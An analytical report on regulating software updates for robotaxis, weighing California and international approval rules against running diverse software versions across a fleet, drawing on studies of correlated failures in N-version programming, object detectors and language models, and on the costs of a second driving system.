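California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need approval in advance. They include a new area or type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, different operating hours, a new vehicle model, and the removal of a restriction on, for example, driving in fog. An ordinary software release is not on the list, so an operator doesn't need prior approval to replace, for example, the software that predicts what other drivers will do. However, the DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a release adds a function that was missing from the permit application.

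To get approval for a change on the list, most manufacturers must drive at least 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case. Adding a weather restriction doesn't require this approval, so an operator can still bar its cars from flooded roads within hours.

The California rules don't require manufacturers to stage a rollout or to be able to reverse one. But a manufacturer must not let the ADS of a vehicle that somebody else owns or leases drive on public roads until the vehicle has the available updates that the manufacturer has validated and released, which pushes these vehicles towards a single version. Waymo's own cars are exempt, but the rule would apparently cover robotaxis that a partner such as Uber buys from the developer, so the partner couldn't keep using an older release that it trusted more. A manufacturer can presumably still stage an update by releasing it to one group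 of vehicles at a time, though the rules don't address this.

California's DMV can ask which software version a vehicle was running in an incident. The January 2026 draft of its companion rules for test vehicles, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also required manufacturers to give the software version on each test vehicle. The draft's 14 topics for a safety case include testing, maintenance and incident response, but none is specifically about releasing software updates or reversing them.

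A manufacturer must send the DMV its recall report on the day it files the report with NHTSA. The DMV may then immediately suspend the vehicles under an open recall that concerns their automated driving system. If a fleet runs one software version, that can mean every vehicle. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covered its whole fleet and still had no remedy at the end of November, so the DMV could apparently have suspended every Waymo car in the state. An operator with two separate driving systems would risk suspension only of the vehicles that used the faulty one.

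The DMV also has milder options. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and the rules let the DMV require a test driver in the car. An order to run fewer cars or put drivers back in them is the closest California's rules come to requiring a staged rollout, but the DMV would issue one only after something had gone wrong.

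| | Before an update | During the rollout | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturer checks whether an existing approval is affected | Old software or a safe state if installation fails | No recall rule; national law applies |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Approval relies on safety management and a safety case | Monitoring in service | Reporting in service |
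| China | Approval if the update concerns autonomous driving | Driver assistance must match the approved upgrade (2025 draft) | Recall, even if the remedy is wireless |
| US federal law | No approval | No rule | Report within five working days; free remedy |
| California | Approval only for listed changes, such as new areas | Privately owned vehicles must install released updates before driving | Recall report to the DMV the same day; possible suspension |

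### Should regulators approve major changes in advance?

If a regulator approves a driverless vehicle only once and the company can then replace its software, the approved version may soon be out of use. China's market regulator wants control over updates before they are released. With its August 2025 draft, it aims to stop companies from sending customers underdeveloped driver assistance and from quietly repairing defects they should report.

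The Netherlands took the other side in the UN talks, proposing in October 2026 that regulators check how a company manages its AI, from training data and testing to change control and monitoring on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one advantage of the proposal is that it avoids "re-approval of model updates".

The usual objection to requiring approval for each update is that it delays safety corrections. In California, the DMV has 30 working days, about six weeks, just to tell a manufacturer whether its application is complete. In the earlier example, where a known fault causes 0.3 errors a day across the fleet, a six-week wait for approval would add about 13 errors.

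Prior approval could prevent more errors than it caused if it stopped enough bad releases. Suppose 5% of releases contain a serious new fault and reviewers catch half of those. Each review then has a 1 in 40 chance of stopping a bad release, so the average fault stopped would have to be one that would have caused more than 500 errors to make up for the 13 errors each review causes. Even if the school-bus fault caused five errors for each of its 12 citations, the total would be only 60, although a fault that killed people would count for more.

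This is a strong argument against making corrections wait for review, but a weaker one against reviewing a new feature that repairs nothing. A regulator could let corrections go out at once and require approval only for major changes. But companies often combine the two. Waymo's school-bus hotfix contained other improvements, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to call almost any release a correction. The regulator could require that an exempt correction contain nothing else, but the company would then have more separate releases to test.

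A major change is also hard to define. California's list is easy to apply, but a new prediction method isn't on it. A rule covering every change to a learned model would include that method, but also a large share of all other releases. The problem is worse with end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions, because retraining the model may alter its behaviour anywhere. In a paper presented to the UN group in October, Japan noted how hard it is to see how these models reach decisions or to find the root cause of an accident.

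It is also unclear whether a reviewer would catch half of the bad releases. Waymo's own engineers missed the school-bus fault even with full access to the software. The California DMV asks for much less than full access, even when it issues a first permit. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence itself may be highly technical and voluminous. A reviewer working from such a description would probably have learned only that a new prediction method had passed its tests, and would still have had to think of asking for a test with a stopped school bus.

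A regulator could require that, with a fixed set of simulated scenarios for every release, covering school buses, closed lanes and police hand signals. Once the simulations existed, a run might take hours instead of weeks, so even urgent corrections could be tested. The tests would catch known faults that had returned but would do little against new ones. To address new faults, a regulator could add staged rollouts to the procedures that Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to document. The company would set the stages and the thresholds for stopping in advance, and no individual release would have to wait for an official's approval.

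## Would vehicles running different software fail on different occasions?

An operator could run different software on different vehicles so that a defect affects only part of its fleet. Engineers call this version diversity. It works only if the versions tend to fail on different occasions. If two versions both misread the cones closing off a lane, as many cars drive into that lane as would with a single version, and the operator has two programs to maintain instead of one.

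### Where the variety could come from

The simplest way to run different software across a fleet is to keep some vehicles on the previous release. Web services do this for a few weeks to find faults, whereas a robotaxi operator would do it all the time as insurance. Each release would roll out in stages, and the next one would be ready before the current one reached every vehicle.

In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, and a computer compares the outputs and takes the majority. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Some airliners' flight computers use this method.

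Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend variety for road vehicles, nearly all of it within a single vehicle. They suggest learned models that differ in architecture or training data (model diversity), different development tools, and sensors from different manufacturers. They consider trusted checkers, separate systems that monitor the main one, essential for a high level of safety.

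A city also gets a variety of software when several companies operate there. Nobody has to plan it, although a regulator could encourage it by giving permits to more than one company.

### Between vehicles or inside each one

Running different software on different vehicles limits how many fail together. In the earlier example of 4,000 identical vehicles, a trigger that occurs on 1 day in 100 causes about 100 errors. Suppose half of the vehicles switch to a different driving system, which has an equally serious defect with an unrelated trigger. Trigger days become twice as common, but each usually causes about 50 errors instead of 100. The average stays at one error a day, while the variance falls from 100 to about 50. Both triggers occur on the same day only about once in 27 years.

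Running both systems in every car may prevent the error. If either system can make the car stop, the car errs only when both fail. Suppose the triggers are unrelated and, on a day when both occur, each system has a separate 1 in 40 chance of failing. The fleet would then average one error in about 11 years instead of one a day. However, there would be more needless stops, because the cars would also stop whenever either system wrongly detected a danger.

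These figures depend on the triggers being unrelated. If both systems have the same trigger, splitting the fleet between them changes nothing, and putting both in every car helps only if they react differently to it. Even with both in every car, a situation that makes both fail would still be a common-cause failure for the whole fleet.

### Why separate teams fail in the same places

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs will tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some situations are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model. The difficulty $\theta(x)$ of a situation $x$ is the chance that a program fails in it, if one picks the program at random from all those a team might have written. Two separately written programs both fail in $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$.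 Averaged over all the situations that arise in use, this is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together more often than that unless every situation is equally difficult. When one program fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

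Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

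Suppose a car meets two kinds of difficult situation equally often, low sun and heavy spray from lorries. A driving system that relies mainly on cameras fails in 9% of low-sun situations and 1% of spray situations. Another system relies mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and fails in 1% of low-sun situations and 9% of spray situations. Each system therefore fails in 5% of these situations.

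| | Both fail in low sun | Both fail in spray | Both fail on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camera-based systems | 0.81% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| One system of each kind | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| If failures were independent | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The variance adds 0.16 percentage points to the independent value for the two camera-based systems, while the covariance subtracts the same amount for the mixed pair.

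A rare type of situation that is hard for every system can undo this advantage. Suppose 1% of situations are flooded roads, where each system fails half the time. The mixed pair now fails together in 0.34% of situations, slightly more than the 0.30% that independence would give, so the covariance has become positive. The two systems still complement each other in the other 99% of situations.

Ordinary driving is probably closer to an example from Littlewood and colleagues in which 99% of situations never cause a failure. On average, a single program fails in 58 of every 10,000 situations and two programs fail together in 37, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together in fewer than one of every 10,000 situations.

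A method that differs greatly from the first may also be worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a pair with one poor program can fail more often than two programs written using the better method. The effect is more direct in a split fleet, because half of the cars would run the worse system with nothing to correct it.

An operator can't easily work out which case applies to its own software. To estimate $\theta(x)$ for one situation, it would need to test many separately written programs in it, and it is unlikely to have more than two. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how far failures coincide rather than assume it. According to Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

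### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-detection program from one specification. Each version had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs and then ran on a million more, which simulated years of use. Six versions never failed. The average version failed on about 700 inputs and the worst on about 9,000. But versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

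Having three versions vote still cut failures by 94%, from about 700 of the million inputs for the average single version to about 40 for the average group. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs, so the actual number was about 27 times higher than predicted. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

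Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind these shared failures had no obvious connection. Some were in completely unrelated parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. Two driving systems could likewise share no code and still fail at the same freeway closure.

The critics, computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected that the "classroom programmers" had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

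Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the six-program study had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, with one of their critics on the team, did test for independence and also rejected it. The average failure rate in that study was 0.6% for one program and 0.02% for three together, which is 30 times lower.

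The reply is convincing on independence. Knight and Leveson also cite discouraging evidence on whether better testing would remove the shared faults. In a study of eight programs, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

A critic argued that a voting system fails only if its programs agree on a wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson also counted cases in which no majority gave the right one. This difference matters more for cars than it did for the students' programs, because a robotaxi can usually stop if its systems disagree. Stopping is better than driving into roadworks, but a car stopped in a fast freeway lane is also a hazard.

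Later results also suggest that using different programs reduces failures, but they don't support the idea that the programs fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a second, different program reduces failures by a factor of 10 to 100 on average, based on the 1986 data and a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. Littlewood and colleagues describe a smaller gain in an experiment with professional programmers, where a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures.

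It is uncertain how far this applies to driving. The students had a specification with one right answer for each input. No complete specification of good driving exists, so two companies could each build exactly what they intended and still both omit the same situation.

### Do learned models make different mistakes?

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the overlap directly for object detectors, the models that find cars and pedestrians in camera images. They drove a car through a simulated town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras. In one test, they ran up to five different detectors on the same images. In the other, they ran a single detector on images from cameras up to 60 cm to either side of the first. The table shows the average share of objects that every detector in the group got wrong, either by missing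 them or by reporting something that wasn't there.

| Detectors or cameras | Different detectors, same camera | Same detector, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding a second detector halved the shared errors, while adding a second camera position cut them by only a fifth. The first two detectors each got a little under a fifth of the objects wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3.4% of the objects instead of 9.6%. Each further detector helped less, and the fifth hardly helped at all. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, since the objects that the earlier detectors all got wrong are hard for every detector.

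The table shows the best a car could do if it always knew which detector was right. In practice it has to combine their outputs by a rule, and the gain is much smaller. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector scored 0.588. Combining four detectors, and accepting an object when at least half of them reported it, raised the score to 0.609, but adding the weakest detector as a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

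Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found the same difficulty with traffic signs. They trained three models of different designs on the same pictures. The best one recognised 98.13% of the test signs. A simple majority vote did slightly worse, at 97.88%, because two weaker models could outvote the best one. Giving more weight to safer models and to confident answers raised the result to 98.40% and reduced dangerous confusions, such as reading a low speed limit as a high one, from 17 to 11 among about 6,300 signs. The improvement is real but small for running three models instead of one.

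The type of fault also matters. Jha, Cui and colleagues describe a system called DiverseAV in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*. It runs two copies of one driving program and gives them alternate frames from the sensors. Successive frames show nearly the same scene but differ in their individual bits. If a damaged processor corrupts one copy, the two outputs diverge and the car can raise an alarm. In tests with artificial faults in the graphics processors, DiverseAV caught 87% of the dangerous ones. But Jha and colleagues exclude errors of the learned models. If one copy misinterprets a school bus in one frame, the other will probably misinterpret it in the next.

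Small differences in input sometimes prevent a software failure. Littlewood and colleagues report a follow-up with the 1986 programs in which researchers slightly altered an input that had caused a failure and ran the program again. Depending on the fault, the program failed again from 0% to 99% of the time. This may partly explain why some of Waymo's cars erred at a closure that others running the same software passed safely.

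### Complete driving systems in the same scenes

A detector is only one part of a driving system, and two systems that recognise different objects could still make the same wrong decision. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested eight research systems in the same set of situations, such as lane changes and junctions. All eight failed in at least two types of situation when they had to switch from driving cautiously to moving ahead. The school-bus fault was roughly of this kind, since Waymo's cars waited and then set off too soon. Other failures were less widely shared. Three systems got stuck while changing lanes, and only two were seen to leave their assigned route.

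*Fail2Drive* (2026) tested several driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator, with obstacles and road users that they had not met in training. In the category with the largest losses, the scores of four models fell by an average of 54%. One model, PlanT, received the exact position of every object from the simulator and still lost almost 70%, so poor vision can't have been the reason. The models differed in design, but they had all trained in the same simulator and learned patterns peculiar to it. In unfamiliar situations, they tended to keep following the lane instead of stopping.

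Learned planners, which choose a car's path once other software has located the objects around it, also seem more likely to fail in the same scenes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two planners on 82 scenes in which the car ahead brakes. Changing one setting used to generate the scenes raised the failure rate from 14% to 57% for one planner and from 9% to 28% for the other. If a car met the two sets of scenes equally often and the planners failed independently within each set, both would fail in 8.6% of scenes, compared with 6.6% if their failures were independent overall. The true overlap could be larger, because some scenes within a set are presumably harder than others.

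*Challenger* (2025) generated videos in which another car behaves aggressively, and reviewed some of the failures of two end-to-end driving models. Both models sometimes mispredicted the other car's path. At other times they predicted it fairly well but still planned a path that led to a collision.

Tests with deliberately altered images show that some weaknesses are specific to one model or design. In *Off the Rails* (2026), alterations that misled one of four driving models almost never misled a model of a different design, though they partly carried over within one family of models. *UniAda* (2026) found only weak carry-over even between two related models. But such images exploit the inner workings of one particular model, so these results probably understate how many natural situations would make both models fail. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through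 Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used tests on a mapping model to find more natural-looking changes to road scenes, and these changes also shifted the path of a separate driving model by about half a metre on average. A standard attack, which calculates small pixel changes to mislead a model, shifted the path nearly as much, so the changes may not have carried over because they looked natural.

### What larger studies of language models add

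The largest measurements of shared errors concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often.

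More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The theory of difficulty offers one possible reason. Suppose programs fail in 1% of ordinary situations and 20% of odd ones, and odd situations make up 1% of the total. If one program fails, the chance that a second one fails too is about 4%. If developers then remove all the ordinary failures, each program fails a sixth as often, but the chance that a second fails when the first does rises to 20%. The failures of competing robotaxi companies' software might also overlap more as the software improves.

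Kim and colleagues mostly measured whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which matters most for voting inside a car. For a split fleet, it matters more whether the models are wrong at the same time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

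Voting can fail to improve accuracy when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is a little like a city with several robotaxi companies. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of this gap would exist even if the models made no errors, since every competent firm should turn down an unsuitable applicant.

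These results can't give a figure for driving, because language models learn from much of the same text, whereas robotaxi companies train largely on recordings from their own cars. They do show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two systems will make different errors. Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and that people have begun experimenting with this again. But if one language model writes every version, it may misread the specification the same way each time.

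### How different is the previous release?

Like rollback, keeping some cars on the previous release would protect them from regressions, such as the school-bus fault, but not from latent defects already in that release.

An experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, though unrelated to driving, gives a rough idea of how many errors two software versions might share. They trained a model to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test records rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 records that it had previously classified correctly. Based on these rounded percentages, the new model made about 1,700 errors, roughly 900 of which the old model had also made. If the two models' errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 40.

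About half of the new model's errors were new, and the old model would have been a useful check on those records. But the old model made about 3,000 errors that retraining had removed. In a fleet split evenly between the two, each new fault would have caused a smaller cluster of errors, but there would have been more errors in total than in a fleet running only the new model.

Nagao and Machida tested several detectors, including three generations of the YOLO family. Any two of these three shared errors on 14.5% to 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of different designs. SSD, a detector from outside the family, shared about as many errors with each of the three, so Nagao and Machida's explanation, that the YOLO detectors are related, can't be the whole one.

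In *Beyond Crash* (2026), altered images also carried over between closely related driving models. Images prepared for one model worked about as well on a variant with somewhat different internal parts. They also worked about as well on a copy of that variant after further training, so the training had evidently not removed the weakness.

Retraining can also weaken a safeguard inside a car. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a vehicle whose camera system happens to cover for a certain lidar failure. If retraining improves the camera system on average but makes it worse in those cases, the two may start to fail together. They had not seen this happen in a vehicle, but found nothing to rule it out. Engineers would therefore have to test the pair again after every update.

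Their test vehicle, a converted golf cart, shows how a checker can fall short even when it uses a different sensor and different software. The cart's lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot and make the cart brake. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed obstacles there or misjudged their distance, a problem the simulation had not revealed.

### Different brands, same supplier

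Two robotaxi brands in a city may run the same driving system, for example if Uber and another partner both buy their vehicles from Pony.ai. A defect in that system could then be in both fleets.

Companies that write their own driving software may still share a supplier of chips, maps, sensors or partly trained models. A fault in one of these could affect competitors on the same day, as CrowdStrike's faulty data affected many unrelated companies in 2024. Even a shared part that works properly can make models alike. In Nagao and Machida's test, the detectors FCOS and RetinaNet used the same standard network to process the image. FCOS shared errors with RetinaNet on 8.7% of objects, slightly more than the 7.1% to 8.3% it shared with each of the other five detectors.

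Outsiders may not be able to see connections between companies' software. Kim and colleagues found two language models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A regulator that wanted a city's driverless vehicles to run truly different software would have to ask companies what they buy, and perhaps also test their vehicles in the same situations.

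### Waymo's two generations

Waymo runs its fifth- and sixth-generation systems on different vehicles in one fleet, so comparing them might show whether different systems fail on different occasions. The flood recall covered both, which reflects Waymo's judgement that they would behave alike. The report NHTSA published doesn't show that both failed, since it describes only one car in floodwater and doesn't give that car's generation.

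The construction-zone recall of June 2026 covered only the fifth generation, but this doesn't show that the sixth was free of the defect, because only the recalled vehicles could drive on freeways without a human driver, according to NHTSA's copy of the report.

The November recall over closed freeway lanes is more informative, because by then the errors involved both generations. A newer generation from the same company didn't prevent this kind of error, which is unsurprising if the two share much of their software. Waymo doesn't say in its recall reports how much they share.

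Cars from two companies would provide a better test. Suppose both companies' cars encounter the same 100 closures, and each company has errors at ten of them. If the errors were independent, they would coincide at about one closure. Coinciding at five or more would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 such comparisons, and would be strong evidence that the same closures are hard for both. The companies would have to report the closures their cars passed safely as well as those where they erred.

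## What would a mixed fleet cost?

Splitting a fleet between two driving systems could make it less likely that every vehicle has a defect at the same time, but it would not lower the expected number of vehicles with a defect, even if the two systems always failed on different occasions. The operator would also have to test, maintain and repair both systems, and if the second were less safe than the first, riders and other road users would face more risk.

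### What an extra version buys

Suppose an operator divides its vehicles equally among $k$ versions, and each version has a probability $q$ of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. Let $X_i$ be 1 if version $i$ is faulty and 0 if it isn't. The faulty share of the fleet, $F$, is the average of the $X_i$, and its expected value is $q$ however many versions there are. Each $X_i$ has a variance of $q(1-q)$. The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, so

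$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \frac{k\,q(1-q)}{k^2} = \frac{q(1-q)}{k}$$

The table uses a $q$ of 10%.

| Versions | Expected faulty share | Variance of that share | Chance of a fault in at least one version | Chance of a fault in every vehicle | The same chance if versions are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.09 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.045 | 19% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.0225 | 34% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

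With four versions instead of one, the operator is more than three times as likely to have a faulty version on the road, but a fault in one version affects only a quarter of the vehicles.

Much of the gain disappears if the versions tend to be faulty together, as tests of separately written software suggest they will. The last column assumes that in half of all cases the versions stand or fall together, perhaps because every team overlooked the same situation, and that in the other half their faults are unrelated. The correlation $\rho$ between any two versions is then 0.5. A second version nearly halves the chance of a fault in every vehicle, but the third and fourth together lower it only from 5.5% to 5.0%. The variance becomes

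$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = q(1-q)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

and no number of versions can bring it below $\rho\,q(1-q)$.

A second system can also keep part of the fleet working while engineers repair the rest. Waymo couldn't do this on freeways in November 2026 because both generations of its system had driven into closed lanes.

### Each version needs its own miles

By the $3/\lambda$ rule, an operator needs 30 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its software causes fewer than one per 10 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles that each drive 150 miles a day covers 600,000 miles a day, so it takes 50 days to drive that far. If the operator wants the same confidence in every version, each additional version requires another 30 million miles, or 50 more days of driving by the whole fleet.

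| Versions | Miles a day for each version | Days until each has 30 million miles | Miles for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 50 | 30 million |
| 2 | 300,000 | 100 | 60 million |
| 4 | 150,000 | 200 | 120 million |

An operator that releases a new version every two months could barely finish this test on a single version before replacing it, and would never finish in time if it ran two versions.

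Pooling the miles doesn't solve the problem, because the total only bounds the average crash rate of the two versions. If each version drives 15 million miles without a serious crash, the operator has 30 million miles in total and can claim that the two average fewer than one serious crash per 10 million miles. For either version alone, it can claim only that the rate is below two per 10 million.

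Running several versions adds less test driving if the versions are closely related. Zhao and colleagues treat a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained learned component as a change that can alter the failure rate. For smaller updates, they accept an unchanged rate as a possible first approximation, for instance if a separate safety system prevents most accidents whatever the main software does. Two successive releases might then need far less than twice the driving of one. But evidence carries over from one release to the next only because most of the software is the same, so most of the latent defects are probably the same too. It is therefore hard to see how an operator could avoid much of the extra driving and still get a fleet whose versions have largely different defects.

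### A weaker second system

The same fleet drives 219 million miles a year. If all its vehicles run software that has one injury crash per million miles, there are 219 such crashes a year. If half the vehicles switch to a second system with 20% more crashes per mile, the half with the better software has 109.5 crashes and the other half has 131.4. The total is 240.9, an increase of 21.9, or 10%. In general, the percentage increase is the weaker system's share of the miles multiplied by the percentage by which its crash rate exceeds the better system's.

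The only benefit to set against these 22 crashes is that fewer errors coincide. Suppose a fault that strikes the whole fleet in one day turns up once in ten years on average. Let $A$ be the extra harm done because the errors coincide, over and above what they would do on separate days, measured in ordinary injury crashes. If this extra harm grows with the square of the number of errors, splitting the fleet halves it, since such faults turn up twice as often but each does a quarter as much extra harm. The expected saving is

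$$\frac{A}{10} - \frac{2}{10}\cdot\frac{A}{4} = \frac{A}{20}$$

a year. To make up for 22 crashes, $A$ would have to be about 440. The coincidence alone, leaving aside the errors themselves, would have to be as bad as 440 injury crashes, far beyond anything in Waymo's record.

If the second system had only 1% more crashes than the first, there would be about one extra crash a year, and an $A$ of 22 would be enough. The case for a mixed fleet therefore depends heavily on how good the second system is. A company that has put its best engineers and most of its data into one system will have trouble building another with a crash rate within 1% of the first, and it would also have trouble measuring crash rates precisely enough to tell whether it had succeeded.

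### What a second system costs to build

No operator appears to have published the cost of a second complete driving system, so the best guide is what companies spend on the first. Pony AI spent $60.1 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $44.6 million. That is about $240 million a year, or $87,000 for each of its 2,768 robotaxis. If a second system cost the same, the company's cash and similar assets of about $1.15 billion would last roughly two years instead of nearly four.

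These are rough estimates. Pony AI's budget also covers trucks and new vehicle models, which a second robotaxi system wouldn't duplicate, but one year's budget leaves out earlier spending on the first system. The cost per vehicle also depends heavily on fleet size. For a company with 20,000 robotaxis, the same $240 million would come to $12,000 a vehicle.

*Galapagos* (2024) says that the time and resources needed to develop software generally grow at least in proportion to the number of versions. An operator can spend less by varying only some of the parts. In *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025), which concerns systems that run as several copies on different computers, programmers rewrote only two or three of eight groups of components in other languages. If a driving system's costs were spread evenly over eight such groups, varying two or three of them would cost Pony AI about $60 million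 to $90 million a year. A second prediction method in half the fleet might have kept the school-bus regression out of those cars, but it would not have protected them from a defect in the parts that all the cars still shared.

Cheap versions written by AI can still share many faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 missile-program experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. The other 21 often had the same fault, and in 121 of their 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points instead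 of the smallest circle that contains them.

If an operator picked one of these 48 programs at random for its whole fleet, there would be a 44% chance that every vehicle had a fault. If it picked two and split the fleet, the chance of a fault somewhere would rise to 69%, but the chance that both halves failed on exactly the same inputs would be only 11%. So even versions whose failures are strongly correlated limit the damage somewhat. Either way, the average failure rate would be 387 per million inputs. Having three programs vote lowered it to 131, but all three would have to run in the same vehicle.

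*Jas* (2026) argues that AI-assisted programming has changed the economics of writing multiple versions of the same program, which most developers had abandoned as too expensive. For a robotaxi company, writing the program is only part of the cost. A second driving system still needs training data, simulation, supervised driving and millions of miles on the road, and a coding agent can't supply these.

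### Could the same money do more for one version?

A second version of the software can recover some of its cost through testing, even if it never drives a passenger. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so they don't have to work out the right answer to each test beforehand. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment in which this method found 31 of 33 faults in reactor-protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. The engineers who wrote two dissimilar programs for the Airbus A310's slats and flaps thought the approach had cost no more overall, because comparing the programs replaced much of the usual testing. *Jas* also recommends using several implementations to test one another instead of having them vote.

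A robotaxi operator could likewise compare prediction methods in simulation. If one predicts that a stopped school bus will move off and another predicts that it will stay, an engineer should look at the scene. Disagreements would be far more common than in a reactor program because there are often several acceptable ways to drive through a junction, so someone would have to sort the dangerous disagreements from the harmless ones.

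In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that multiple versions are more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Bishop was more doubtful, since a single version would also improve if it received all the money for testing and analysis. But both were discussing versions that run side by side in one system. If each version has a 90% chance of being free of faults, Bishop's formula gives a group of three a 97% chance of having a fault-free majority. In a fleet split three ways between the same versions, the expected share of faulty vehicles is still 10%. Hatton's case for multiple versions is therefore much weaker for a split fleet, while Bishop's objection still applies in full.

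### Maps, remote staff and roadside crews

Running costs would rise as well, though no operator seems to publish them by software version. Operators would need to test every map change with each version. An operator with two generations of vehicle and four software versions could have eight combinations to approve.

The versions also have to be compatible with each other. Bishop gives the example of a railway signalling system in which either of two trains may go first, as long as all the programs make the same choice. Two robotaxis that meet at a narrow gap have a similar problem. If their versions use different rules for who gives way, both cars may wait or both may go, even if each rule is sound on its own. With one version, engineers only have to test how it interacts with itself, but two versions make three pairings and four make ten, counting each version paired with itself.

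Remote agents would have to know which software version each car was running. If one version treated an agent's answer as permission to go and another treated it as one piece of evidence among several, a mistake like the one in Austin would have different consequences, and agents would need different training for each version. Police officers and firefighters would have a harder time, since they can't tell from the roadside which version a car is running. An officer who has learned that these cars stop for a raised hand needs all of them to do so.

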